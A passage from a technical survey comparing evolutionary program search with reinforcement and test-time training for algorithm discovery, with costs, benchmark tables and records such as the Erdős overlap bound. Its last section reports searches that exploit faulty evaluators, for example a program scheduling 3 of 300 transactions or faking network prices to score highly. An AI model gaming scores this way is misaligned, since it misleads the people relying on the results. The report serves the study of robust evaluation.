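| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA led by about 6 points on average, but nearly all of that came from the two document tasks. On the other four, its average lead was less than 1 point. The reason may be the kind of instruction GEPA added, as in its prompt for HotpotQA. The original prompt only listed the text the model would receive and asked for a search query. GEPA's version added that the first search has usually found only one of the documents needed, and that the next query should look for what is missing. If the model could already write such a query, it only needed the instruction. GRPO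 did better on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, perhaps because instructions help less when the model lacks the skill. But its six-point lead is weak evidence, because it amounts to about two of the 30 problems in AIME 2025.

GRPO's results also look low for a trained model. It gained one point on HotpotQA and ended below the original model on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues note that such training typically takes tens of thousands of rollouts, and that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands, so 24,000 is a fairly small run. The main comparison used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but they report a similar result when GRPO could change all the weights. The experiment is good evidence that evolving prompts works better than GRPO when rollouts are limited, but it doesn't show how well GRPO would do with many more.

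### Rollouts are not tokens

Over complete runs, GEPA used about 6 times fewer rollouts than GRPO on average, and between 3 and 13 times fewer on individual tasks. Its best-known figure, up to 35 times fewer, comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt. The full search used 3,593, because nobody could know at rollout 678 that no better prompt would follow.

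GEPA could probably use even fewer rollouts. It used most of its rollouts to score prompts on the validation set, and only 79 to 737 training rollouts to guide its rewriting of prompts before it reached its best results. A smaller validation set would reduce the number of rollouts but raise the risk of choosing a prompt that scored well by chance.

A count of rollouts leaves out some of the compute that both methods use. GEPA also calls a model to read the results and write each new prompt, and GRPO also has to calculate changes to the weights. Counting attempts also can't replace measuring compute because candidates differ widely in how many tokens they use, as Oved and colleagues found.

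Evolved prompts can also take more compute to use. The original HotpotQA prompt was one sentence, while the evolved one is about a page long, and the model has to process all of it at every use. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead, so it adds no text to the prompt. For a system that answers millions of questions, processing the longer prompt could eventually take more compute than the search that produced it.

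### A search that pays only once

GEPA is an evolutionary search, but it has the same goal as training. Agrawal and colleagues use a single formula for both, the average score on new questions, and allow a method to change either the prompts or the weights. GEPA runs its search once and reuses the prompt, so the search compute belongs under *T* in the break-even calculation. Unlike the result of an AlphaEvolve search for one packing, the prompt has to work on questions that weren't used in the search.

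Unlike trained weights, an evolved prompt can also be used unchanged with a different model. Agrawal and colleagues tested prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, and its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the average to 65.2.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried GEPA on individual programming problems, having GPT-4o write low-level routines for an AMD chip. The score was the share of the chip's vector hardware that a routine kept busy. With up to ten rounds of revision, the model averaged 4.3 percent. Adding GEPA raised this to 30.5 percent, and using one fixed GEPA prompt for every routine reached 26.9 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from general advice that could be found once and reused. They call these results preliminary.

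GEPA's pool also seems to be more useful than the archives in many program searches. On four of the tasks, a version that always rewrote the prompt with the best average gained 6.1 points over the original, compared with 12.4 for GEPA. In program search, always editing the best program worked about as well as any more elaborate method. This may be because a prompt has to handle many different questions, so different prompts can be best on different questions, whereas a packing of 26 circles has only one score.

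### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

Before AlphaEvolve, DeepMind had searched for algorithms with reinforcement learning systems, each built for one kind of problem. AlphaTensor (2022) treats matrix multiplication as a single-player game. The game starts with the multiplication tensor, each move subtracts a simple (rank-one) tensor from it, and the game ends when only zeros are left. A game with fewer moves gives an algorithm with fewer multiplications. A neural network learns from many games which moves are promising.

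AlphaEvolve's and AlphaTensor's records for 4 × 4 matrices hold in different kinds of arithmetic, so neither beats the other. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve goes beyond AlphaTensor despite being a general system, and cite its improvements for 14 matrix sizes. But they don't credit AlphaTensor with any of the earlier records for those sizes. Other researchers held them, some using numerical solvers and hand-designed searches that involved no learning. The 14 improvements show that AlphaEvolve beat the best earlier results from any method, but they are weaker evidence of its margin over reinforcement learning.

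AlphaDev (2023) builds a program one machine instruction at a time and receives a reward for correctness and speed. It found sorting routines that made part of a standard C++ library up to 70 percent faster on short lists and about 1.7 percent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. AlphaEvolve's published results don't include those routines, so the two systems have no published results on the same problem.

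AlphaDev shows one way reinforcement learning can save compute. Its neural network learned to estimate how fast a program would run, so the system measured the actual speed of fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated. AlphaEvolve runs its evaluator on every candidate, although it can stop early on bad ones. When reliable measurements are slow and the search needs millions of them, a learned estimate can be worth the compute needed to train it.

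Google compared the two approaches on one practical problem, assigning new jobs to machines in a data centre. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's rule performed better than a deep reinforcement learning approach, but they give no scores for the latter. The rule is a formula with four terms, and engineers can read it, predict what it will do and debug it much more easily than a neural network. Novikov and colleagues say these advantages also influenced the choice of AlphaEvolve.

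None of these comparisons separates the effect of the search method from the effect of earlier training. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev learned their games from scratch, while AlphaEvolve started with Gemini models that had been trained on a vast amount of code and mathematics. The compute used for that training isn't counted in the compute for an AlphaEvolve run. A large part of AlphaEvolve's advantage may come from the language model's earlier training.

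### More work on each candidate

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning is the usual way to make those steps useful. Someone searching with such a model must choose between generating many quick candidates and generating fewer with more work on each. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) studied this choice in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, using the 26-circle problem and a budget of 40 million tokens.

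The researchers used OpenEvolve for quick candidates and built Vesper for slower ones. OpenEvolve gets each edit from a single model reply. Vesper gives the parent program to a coding agent, which reads the files, changes the code, runs it, looks at the errors and tries again before submitting a candidate. Both systems used the same OpenAI models and island settings. Vesper's agents used several times as many tokens per candidate, so Vesper tested fewer candidates, but it achieved higher scores.

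Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that improving each candidate is better than adding generations. The result supports this for their two systems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking, because Vesper has other features. Its agents can run their code before submitting it and query a database of earlier attempts and their results. Another agent removes candidates that exploit faults in the evaluator. Ishibashi and colleagues measured the effects of the database and the filtering agent by switching them on and off. The effect of testing and correcting code is harder to separate from that of extra thought, because a coding agent does both.

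A session with one of these agents closely resembles the six-turn refinement that Xu and colleagues tested. In both experiments, correcting a program worked better than writing another one in a single reply. Xu and colleagues also ran AB-MCTS, a tree search that decides at each step whether to write a new program or revise an old one. It used about 40 percent of its steps to write new programs and tested 70 programs per problem, compared with 53 for refinement. The extra programs brought no benefit, as AB-MCTS scored 41 points less than refinement under lenient scoring and 1 point less under the benchmark's own rules.

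Comparing methods at equal token budgets may even understate the case for agents, because an agent's tokens can cost less. An agent sends the earlier part of its session to the model again at every step, and providers often charge much less for text they have recently processed. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which describes another search with coding agents, lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 15 cents per million tokens of new input and 0.3 cents per million for input the provider has stored. For GLM-5.3-Flash, stored input costs a fifth of the normal price. If much of an agent's input is stored, 40 million tokens cost less in an agent's session than in thousands of separate prompts containing different programs.

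### Proofs from reasoning models

In October 2026, AI models solved two well-known problems of a kind that evolutionary search handles badly. One was 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions with three terms each. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented an algorithm whose running time is sub-exponential, meaning 2 to a power that grows more slowly than the number of variables. The exponential time hypothesis, on which many other results about hard problems relied, held that no such algorithm exists. OpenAI refuted the same hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a statement from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the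 proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

The local smoothing conjecture and the 3-SAT result both require proofs, so neither provides the graded score that an evolutionary search needs. Timing a 3-SAT program on formulas with a few hundred variables can't establish how its running time grows for every size.

According to Anthropic's paper, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI's models found their proof of the conjecture on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day. These dates don't show whether reasoning or search takes more compute, because they don't include how many attempts the models made or how much compute they used.

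### Reinforcement learning makes search cheaper

Most evolutionary searches now use models that reinforcement learning has already improved, so in practice the two methods are usually combined. A better model can improve every edit without changes to the search procedure, and AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model.

The break-even formula also applies when training shortens a search instead of replacing it. If $100,000 of training halves the number of calls in a $20 search, at the same price per call, each search saves $10 and the training pays for itself after 10,000 searches. In practice a stronger model also costs more per call. In Georgiev and colleagues' autocorrelation experiment, that extra cost outweighed the saving from fewer calls. It did not on the harder Nikodym problem, where the cheap model never found the best constructions. A stronger model therefore seems most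 valuable for search on problems that weaker models can't solve with any affordable number of calls.

Training for a high average could also hurt search. It favours approaches that usually work over those that rarely do, which may make the model's answers more alike, and a lack of variety can hold up a search. This would fit the finding that adding a few calls to a weaker model sometimes helped, though the experiment did not test whether reinforcement learning was the cause.

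## Does it help to train the model during the search?

In a search with a frozen model, only the archive improves. Test-time training also improves the model, by running reinforcement learning on the search's scored programs during the search. The training covers only the problem to be solved, so it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else. EvoTune (2025), an early system of this kind, is described by Beck and colleagues as continuously refining the model with programs that an evolutionary search produces. Two later systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, provide most of the evidence on whether training during the search helps.

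### ThetaEvolve

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a simplified version of OpenEvolve. It uses one small open model with 8 billion weights, and the prompt can leave out every stored program except the parent. Its archive has room for 10,000 programs, compared with OpenEvolve's 70. At each step the search draws 32 parents and the model writes 16 edits of each, which makes 512 new programs.

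The large archive helps only in long searches. In tests with an even smaller model, a small archive gave better results for roughly the first 20,000 programs, because the search returned to high-scoring programs more often. After that, its results improved very little, and the larger archives overtook it.

A working program earns a reward based on its score, and a failed edit receives a penalty. The penalty is 0.4 if the reply contains no usable edit, 0.3 if the edit changes nothing, 0.2 if the program produces no solution and 0.1 if the solution is invalid. Wang and colleagues also penalise any program that matches one already in the archive. Without this rule, training could teach the model to return the best program unchanged, because almost every real change to a near-record program lowers its score and therefore its reward. The system then trains the model on these rewards with GRPO.

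On four mathematical problems, the 8B model averaged better results over three runs when trained during the search than when frozen, even when the frozen model had 100 steps and the trained one 65. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, the averages were 1.521 with training and 1.549 without. On a problem about 29 × 29 matrices with large determinants, where higher is better, they were 0.570 and 0.552. A 1.5B model gained more on circle packing, reaching 2.35 with training and 2.10 without, although the frozen model had three times as many steps. On the matrix problem, the frozen 1.5B model averaged slightly higher than the trained one with its extra steps (0.492 to 0.481).

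To check whether training had only taught the model to write edits in the right format, Wang and colleagues trained the small model with a reward for well-formed edits alone. Its average on the third autocorrelation inequality was 1.678, no better than the frozen model's 1.677, while training on the real scores reached 1.641.

Training without an archive, always starting from the seed program, did much worse than the full system, and worse even than a frozen model with the archive. As in AlphaEvolve's ablation, a single edit almost never turns the seed into an advanced program, so the model had few successes to learn from.

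### Does the training carry over?

Wang and colleagues took the 1.5B model after 150 steps of training on circle packing, froze it, and used it in new searches. On circle packing, it improved programs faster than the original model and reached a higher final score, though slightly below that of the run that had kept training. On problems it had not trained on, it raised the average score considerably, often to the level of models trained on those problems, but raised the best scores only slightly.

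The model therefore seems to have learned something general about improving programs. It is unclear how general this is, because the problems all call for similar numerical optimisation code. A 1.5B model also has a lot to learn about writing such code, and the team didn't run this test with the 8B model.

### Favouring the best attempts

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) argues that average reward is the wrong goal for training when the aim is to set a record. In the paper's example, the best known running time for a graphics processor routine is 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 might take a breakthrough but would earn nearly the same reward.

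Their system, TTT-Discover, instead maximises

log E[*e*^(*βR*)],

where *R* is the reward of an attempt and *β* controls how much the best attempts dominate. With *β* close to zero, this amounts to maximising the average. As *β* grows, it approaches maximising the best result. In training, each attempt gets the weight

*w* = *e*^(*βR*) / (average of *e*^(*βR*) over the attempts).

Suppose two attempts earn rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, and *β* is 10. Their weights are 2/(1 + *e*) and 2*e*/(1 + *e*), or about 0.54 and 1.46. The system subtracts 1 from each weight, so it makes the first attempt less likely and the second more likely, by equal amounts. Ordinary training would push in the same directions, since the first reward is as far below their average as the second is above it.

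The two methods differ once there is a third attempt. If it earns 1.2, the weights become 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00. The middle attempt earned the average reward, so ordinary training would leave its probability unchanged. TTT-Discover makes it less likely, because only the best attempt has a weight above 1.

No single value of *β* suits a whole search. When rewards differ by only 0.001, a *β* of 10 gives weights of 0.995 and 1.005, and the model learns almost nothing. A *β* large enough to fix this would make early training unstable, because one lucky attempt could get nearly all the weight. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts *β* for each starting program to keep the weights at a fixed distance from equality. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later system built on the same method, sets this distance to what it would be if half the attempts shared all the weight equally.

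### Choosing where to start

TTT-Discover gives every stored program a priority and starts from those with the highest:

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(1 + *T*) / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the best reward among the program's children, or the program's own reward if it has no children. *P* is larger for programs that rank higher in the archive, *T* is the number of times the search has expanded any program, *n* is the number of times it has expanded this program or a descendant, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for rarely expanded programs. It shrinks as a program is expanded more, much as ShinkaEvolve's weights do. Similar rules in earlier systems used the average result of the children, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the best, again because the search needs only one success.

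They tested the parts of the method separately on TriMul, a past competition to write the fastest routine for one step of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Every version of the method had the same number of attempts. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds on the graphics processor they used.

| Training | Starting program | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always from scratch | 5,352 |
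| For average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| For best attempts | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| None | Priority rule | 2,061 |
| For average reward | Priority rule | 1,986 |
| For best attempts, fixed *β* | Priority rule | 1,484 |
| For best attempts | Usually the best program | 1,329 |
| For best attempts | Priority rule | 1,203 |

Building on earlier programs made the biggest difference, and training achieved almost nothing without it. When the search did build on them, training for average reward produced a best routine only 4 percent faster than the one found with a frozen model, while the full method produced one 42 percent faster. A simple rule that starts from the best program nine times out of ten did nearly as well as the priority formula. These results come from one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

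### What $500 buys

A TTT-Discover run has 50 steps. In each step, the model makes 64 attempts from each of eight starting programs, which makes 512 attempts per step and 25,600 per run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume about 3,000 tokens of prompt and 16,000 tokens of output per attempt, or about 490 million tokens in all. They estimate the cost at around $500 per problem on Tinker, a paid training service, or about 2 cents per attempt. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and training changes only a small set of added weights.

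One of the problems is Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that, when each number in the second group is subtracted from each number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce no difference more than once. Mathematicians don't know what this lowest possible count, divided by *n*, approaches as *n* grows. A search can look for a function that describes how densely the first group fills each part of the range, and every valid function proves an upper bound on that limit.

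The table compares TTT-Discover with the best earlier result, from people or AI, and with two searches that used the same model and the same number of attempts (25,600).

| Problem | Best before | Independent sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
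| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58, millions (higher) | 848.37 | 772.43 | – | 848.41 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set a new best in every row except the second autocorrelation inequality. It also fell just short of the top human entries in a second competition for GPU routines. Its improvement was large on TriMul but tiny on the two programming contests.

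The comparison is unfair to OpenEvolve because the service limited each prompt and reply to a combined 32,768 tokens. OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many replies ended before the program was complete. Yuksekgonul and colleagues left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original system. OpenEvolve still came close on the gene-activity data, so with shorter prompts it might have come closer on the other problems too.

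### Hill Sampling

Beck and colleagues question whether a search needs either an archive or training. Their method, Hill Sampling, stores only the best program so far. In each round, a frozen model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if the edit scores at least as well. Accepting ties lets the search move between equally good programs.

Hill Sampling set the latest record on circle packing and was also tested on two other problems, with a different open model for each. On the Erdős problem, a model with 24 billion weights reached 0.380898 after 70 rounds of 512 edits, which took 12 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Those 96 processor-hours would cost about $290 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Hill Sampling reached 0.380882, close to the 0.380876 that TTT-Discover reached with a model about six times as large.

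The third problem is to find a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences between its members but few distinct sums. Hill Sampling scored 1.110, well below AlphaEvolve's 1.158, and the other methods in the experiment did no better. The seed program was probably the cause, because it searched only numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. In a separate run, the team removed the seed, described the known solutions in the prompt and switched to gpt-oss-20b. That run reached 99 percent of AlphaEvolve's score.

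On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding parts that other systems use, such as several high-scoring programs, deliberately dissimilar programs, separate populations and the output of each run. None significantly improved the results. This agrees with the thirty-procedure comparison, in which nothing significantly beat editing the best program.

### Evolution on the weights

Beck and colleagues also tested training the model with evolution strategies. In each round, they made 64 slightly different copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights. They then scored one or more programs from each copy and moved the model's weights towards those of the copies whose programs scored well.

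On circle packing, this training raised the average score but not the best one. The best program came from runs with the learning rate set to zero, so that the noise remained but the model didn't learn. In the main comparisons, ordinary sampling from the unchanged model generally did better than either the training or the noise alone, and Hill Sampling did better still on circle packing. Adding evolution strategies to Hill Sampling did not clearly help.

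These results show how training can raise the average without helping a search, but they don't directly test TTT-Discover, which uses gradients. For each attempt, it calculates how every trainable weight should change to make that particular text more or less likely. Evolution strategies instead adjust the weights based only on which random changes went with better scores, and 64 random changes are very few for a model with at least 20 billion weights. If a copy writes one excellent program by luck, the method attributes the score to that copy's random changes.

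Beck and colleagues tried giving much more weight to the best noisy copies of the model, an approach modelled on TTT-Discover's objective, and it didn't help. But TTT-Discover favours the best texts written by a single model, so a direct test would compare its gradient updates with Hill Sampling, using the same model and the same amount of compute.

In several of Beck and colleagues' training runs, the model's choices also became less random. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, restored the randomness but did not improve the results.

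Feng and colleagues had more success with a curiosity bonus. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each token it writes. When the model writes a token outside its top choices, training adds a bonus if the change was harder to predict than usual. Averaged over three runs, training with the bonus beat the same training without it on five of six mathematical problems, with relative gains of up to 18.3 percent. On the two problems they examined most closely, the programs also differed more from one another throughout the search. Test-time training may therefore settle on one approach too early, though the experiment doesn't prove that the extra variety caused the better scores.

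### Notes instead of training

Search experience can also go into the prompt. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a frozen model keep notes on its own search. At regular intervals, the model reads the recent results and updates two collections. One contains practical advice on writing programs that run properly, and the other contains strategies, the ideas behind edits that raised a score. Before each edit, the model looks for strategies that might suit the parent program and turns them into instructions. Half the new programs follow these instructions, and the other half use only the practical advice.

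Liu and colleagues replaced training with notes in the search procedures of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve. With notes, the frozen models beat the trained models' published scores on all five problems and with all three models tested. The leads are small. On the second autocorrelation inequality, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.9537 with neither method, 0.9591 with training and 0.9608 with notes. The scores for training came from the original papers, so luck or differences in setup could account for some of the leads. In the ThetaEvolve comparison, though, training had more chances of a lucky score, because its result was the best of three runs and the result with notes came from a single run.

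The difference in computation is much clearer. With Qwen3-8B, the search with notes used 83 to 85 percent less computation than the search with training, including the calls for writing and using the notes. It also took 48 to 58 percent less time, excluding evaluation. The search with training therefore used about six times as much computation. At that ratio, a sampling baseline with the same compute as TTT-Discover would get about 150,000 attempts instead of 25,600. The comparisons that gave both methods the same number of attempts therefore favored training.

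Combining notes with training didn't help. On the second autocorrelation inequality, Qwen3-8B scored 0.9492 with notes, 0.9472 with training and 0.9441 with both. One possible reason is that the model being trained also wrote the notes, and training on one problem's programs may have made it worse at writing notes.

### The Erdős record

The earliest upper bound in *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, an online list of bounds, is 0.5, from 1955. By 2016 Jan Kristian Haugland had lowered it to 0.380927 with a function made of 51 steps. White (2023) proved in *A new bound for Erdős’ minimum overlap problem* that the constant is greater than 0.379005.

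Together AI's *erdos minimum overlap* (2026) adds a bound of 0.380871 from March 2026. *open-problem-bounds*, the collection that contains *erdos minimum overlap*, attributes this bound to AI agents.

| Method | Date | Model | Cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugland | 2016 | – | – | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Unknown | 0.380924 |
| Independent sampling | January 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | 25,600 attempts | 0.380906 |
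| Hill Sampling | September 2026 | Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | 96 processor-hours | 0.380898 |
| Hill Sampling | September 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | Unknown | 0.380882 |
| TTT-Discover | January 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | About $500 | 0.380876 |
| Together AI | March 2026 | AI agents | Unknown | 0.380871 |
| Search with notes | October 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | No training; dollar cost unknown | 0.380862 |

TTT-Discover's improvement on AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement on Haugland's bound. But all the AI results together lowered the bound by only 0.000065, about 3 percent of the gap between his and White's.

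The table is a poor guide to which method is best. Independent sampling with gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve, so a newer model can matter more than the search procedure. Liu and colleagues also ran TTT-Discover's search with the same model frozen and without notes. This search could build on earlier programs, but it reached only 0.380945, which is 0.000039 worse than independent sampling. Either building on earlier programs doesn't help on this problem, or results vary a lot from run to run. The 0.000039 gap is larger than TTT-Discover's lead over independent sampling, so one run of each method isn't enough to tell which is better.

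Later records may also build on earlier ones. TTT-Discover started from random functions, but *EvoDuet* (2026) searches the web as it works, and one of its programs downloads published solutions to the Erdős problem and refines the best one. A bound obtained this way is weak evidence of how well a system could search from scratch.

### Training a model to search

TTT-Discover trains a model for one problem and starts again for the next. Lee and colleagues wanted the training to carry over, so they trained four open models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, in advance to produce edits that raise a program's score. They had collected edits from many other searches, covering 371 tasks, and trained the models on about 30,000 that had raised the score. They then ran the models in OpenEvolve on tasks left out of the training.

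Over 22 such tasks, they report an average gain of 10.2 percent over the original models, but the gains are very uneven. For the 9B model, most of the average gain on the mathematical and engineering tasks came from circle packing, where its score rose from 1.17 to 1.94, still far below the 2.63 that good searches reach. Without that task, the average gain would be about 4 percent. The 4B model became much worse on the matrix problem, where its score fell from 0.384 to 0.146.

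The choice of training examples mattered greatly. After training on successful edits only, Qwen3-8B improved its bound on the Erdős problem from 0.4036 to 0.3812. When the training data also included edits that had not improved the score, the bound worsened to 0.4921.

Training in advance made little difference once test-time training followed. With an open copy of TTT-Discover, the specially trained 8B model reached 0.380948 on the Erdős problem and the original model reached 0.380956. The two models tied on circle packing. Training on other tasks may mainly help a small model start faster, and a long run of test-time training can also make up for a slow start.

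*PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model during the search to suggest ideas, judge whether they were new and select one to try. A much stronger frozen model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the code. If the small model also had to write the code, a good idea with buggy code would earn a low reward, and training would discourage the idea. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) similarly divides the work between a small trained model and a large frozen one.

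PACEvolve++ is meant for problems where each test is slow, so the model has to learn from a few attempts at a time. Yan and colleagues found that the training methods of both ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover were unstable with such small groups. ThetaEvolve's method, GRPO, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of the rewards. With two attempts, one gets +1 and the other −1, whether their scores differ by a whole point or by a millionth. Late in a search, such a tiny difference may be noise. TTT-Discover's method can put too much weight on one unusual result.

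PACEvolve++ therefore changes its training goal gradually. At first it rewards attempts for beating the group's average, which teaches the model what types of ideas tend to work. Later it rewards them for raising the group's best score. If three attempts score 10, 11 and 15, the third gets credit for 4 points because the best score would be 11 without it, and the others get none.

Yan and colleagues tested this on recommending videos, predicting the effects of protein mutations, and spreading the parts of a large AI model evenly across processors. On the video and protein tasks, the search with a trained advisor found better programs than the same search without training. On the processor task, both searches reached nearly the same result, but the one with training needed half as many rounds. Needing fewer rounds would help most on slow problems such as the video task, where training and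 testing one candidate can take up to 20 minutes.

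## When does a high score not mean a better program?

A score can be too high because the evaluator has a fault or the measurement was lucky, and a program can do well on the test cases but fail on others. The comparisons so far mostly don't account for these problems. Ordinary software testing has them too, but a search makes them worse because it tests thousands of programs and keeps the ones that score highest.

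### Three transactions out of 300

Oved and colleagues found an example when they compared evolution with independent sampling. In one task, the program had to schedule 300 database transactions to finish quickly. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, about five times as high as independent sampling, but it scheduled only 3 of the transactions. Such a short schedule finishes almost immediately, and the evaluator didn't check that the other 297 were included.

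The team re-ran the leading programs and scored each run by its best program that placed all 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's score fell from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04 because all forty of its winning programs had placed every transaction. AdaEvolve lost its large lead, leaving EvoX slightly ahead of the other two procedures.

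Programs with this exploit had won only 3 of the 120 runs. But people often run a search many times and keep the best result, which can easily be an exploit even if exploits are rare. If one run in 40 ends with an exploit that outscores every valid program, the best of 40 runs has a 64 percent chance of being an exploit.

An exploit can also spread within a run. A program that uses it rises to the top of the archive and becomes a parent, and its children usually keep the exploit. An edit that removes the exploit lowers the score, so selection works against removing it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received its score. Independent sampling can produce an exploit too, but later samples don't build on it.

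### Smaller faults are harder to notice

A lead of a few percent attracts less suspicion than a fivefold lead because it looks like ordinary progress. In the Cloudcast routing task, the evaluator took prices from the submitted plan instead of the real network, so a plan with wrong prices could appear to cost a fraction of its true amount. The best program EvoX found produced such a plan. Without that program, EvoX's result fell from 1.08 to 1.05 times that of independent sampling. Rerunning the program gives the same false cost, so Oved and colleagues caught the error only by comparing the plan's network with the real one.

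The evaluator for Prism accepts programs that serve as few as 2 percent of the requests they receive. Such programs scored highest in 22 of 120 runs, and the team excluded them using figures already in the logs. The same weakness in the evaluator might explain SeaEvo's threefold gain on Prism.

The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem check the whole output, and none of the winning programs on those two tasks skipped part of the work.

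### How much overlap counts as none?

Rounding is a problem even for a careful evaluator. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, so two circles that should just touch can seem to overlap slightly. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenEvolve allows an overlap of one millionth in circle packing, ShinkaEvolve allows one ten-millionth and AlphaEvolve allows none.

OpenEvolve's tolerance can add 13 millionths to the sum of the radii of 26 circles, more than 40 times the margin by which ThetaEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve. Wang and colleagues therefore searched with the tolerance but shrank the circles slightly before comparing their result with the records.

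Beck and colleagues also checked their record with no tolerance. Two results posted online had higher reported totals, but both failed the strict check. After these packings were shrunk in a similar way, one total was lower than the team's record and the other was higher in the fifteenth decimal place. That difference means very little, because at that precision the order of the computer's calculations can determine whether a packing is valid.

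Their published evaluator for the Erdős minimum overlap problem is much less strict. It accepts a bound that differs from the recalculated one by about 0.0001, which is more than all the AI improvements on this problem combined (0.000065), so it could accept a false record. Hill Sampling's bound may still be correct, but anyone relying on it should recalculate it from the function itself.

### An evaluator for a different problem

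A more basic error is for the evaluator to measure something other than what the problem asks for. This happened with the third autocorrelation inequality, which concerns the values *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ obtained by combining a function with itself in a certain way. Lower scores are better. The values can be negative, and the problem asks for the one farthest from zero. Leaving out a factor common to both, the correct score and the one in AlphaEvolve's published code are

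correct: max(|*c*₁|, …, |*c*ₙ|)

published: |max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ)|.

If the values are 1 and −3, the correct score is 3, but the published code returns 1. A search using that code can get a good score with a function whose values go far below zero.

Wang and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's bound of 1.4557 doesn't hold under the correct formula, and neither does the earlier bound of 1.4581 that it improved on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* treats the two formulas as separate problems. The bound of 1.4557 is valid for the formula in the code, and AlphaEvolve lowered the bound for the correct formula from 1.4993 to 1.4688. ThetaEvolve's best result, 1.4930, used the correct formula, so comparing it with 1.4557 would make ThetaEvolve look much further behind than it was.

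Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve find loopholes in their own evaluators. Some were weak because they could test a condition such as "positive everywhere" at only finitely many points, so a function could pass at every tested point and still be negative in between.

In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the area under it numerically. The search always found a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. The team says it would now allow only step functions with bounded heights and fixed step widths. The area under such a function is a simple sum, so there is no estimate to exploit. The restriction excludes many functions, but AlphaEvolve still improved the bounds on several related problems under it.

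### The luckiest of 100 programs

Some scores vary from one test to the next even when the evaluator works correctly. A program's running time depends on what else the computer is doing, and an agent's accuracy depends on random choices in the model's output.

Suppose a search tests 100 programs that all have a true score of 50, and each measurement has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 points. The measured scores average 50, but the highest will usually be about 55. With 10 programs it will be about 53, and with 1,000 about 56.5. A longer search will therefore usually produce a higher best score even if it finds no better program.

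Noise also leads the search to choose the wrong program. Suppose the true scores vary too, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 programs will be about 2.5 points above the average. The program with the highest measured score will appear to be 5.6 points above it, but its true lead will average only 1.1 points, less than half the lead of the best program.

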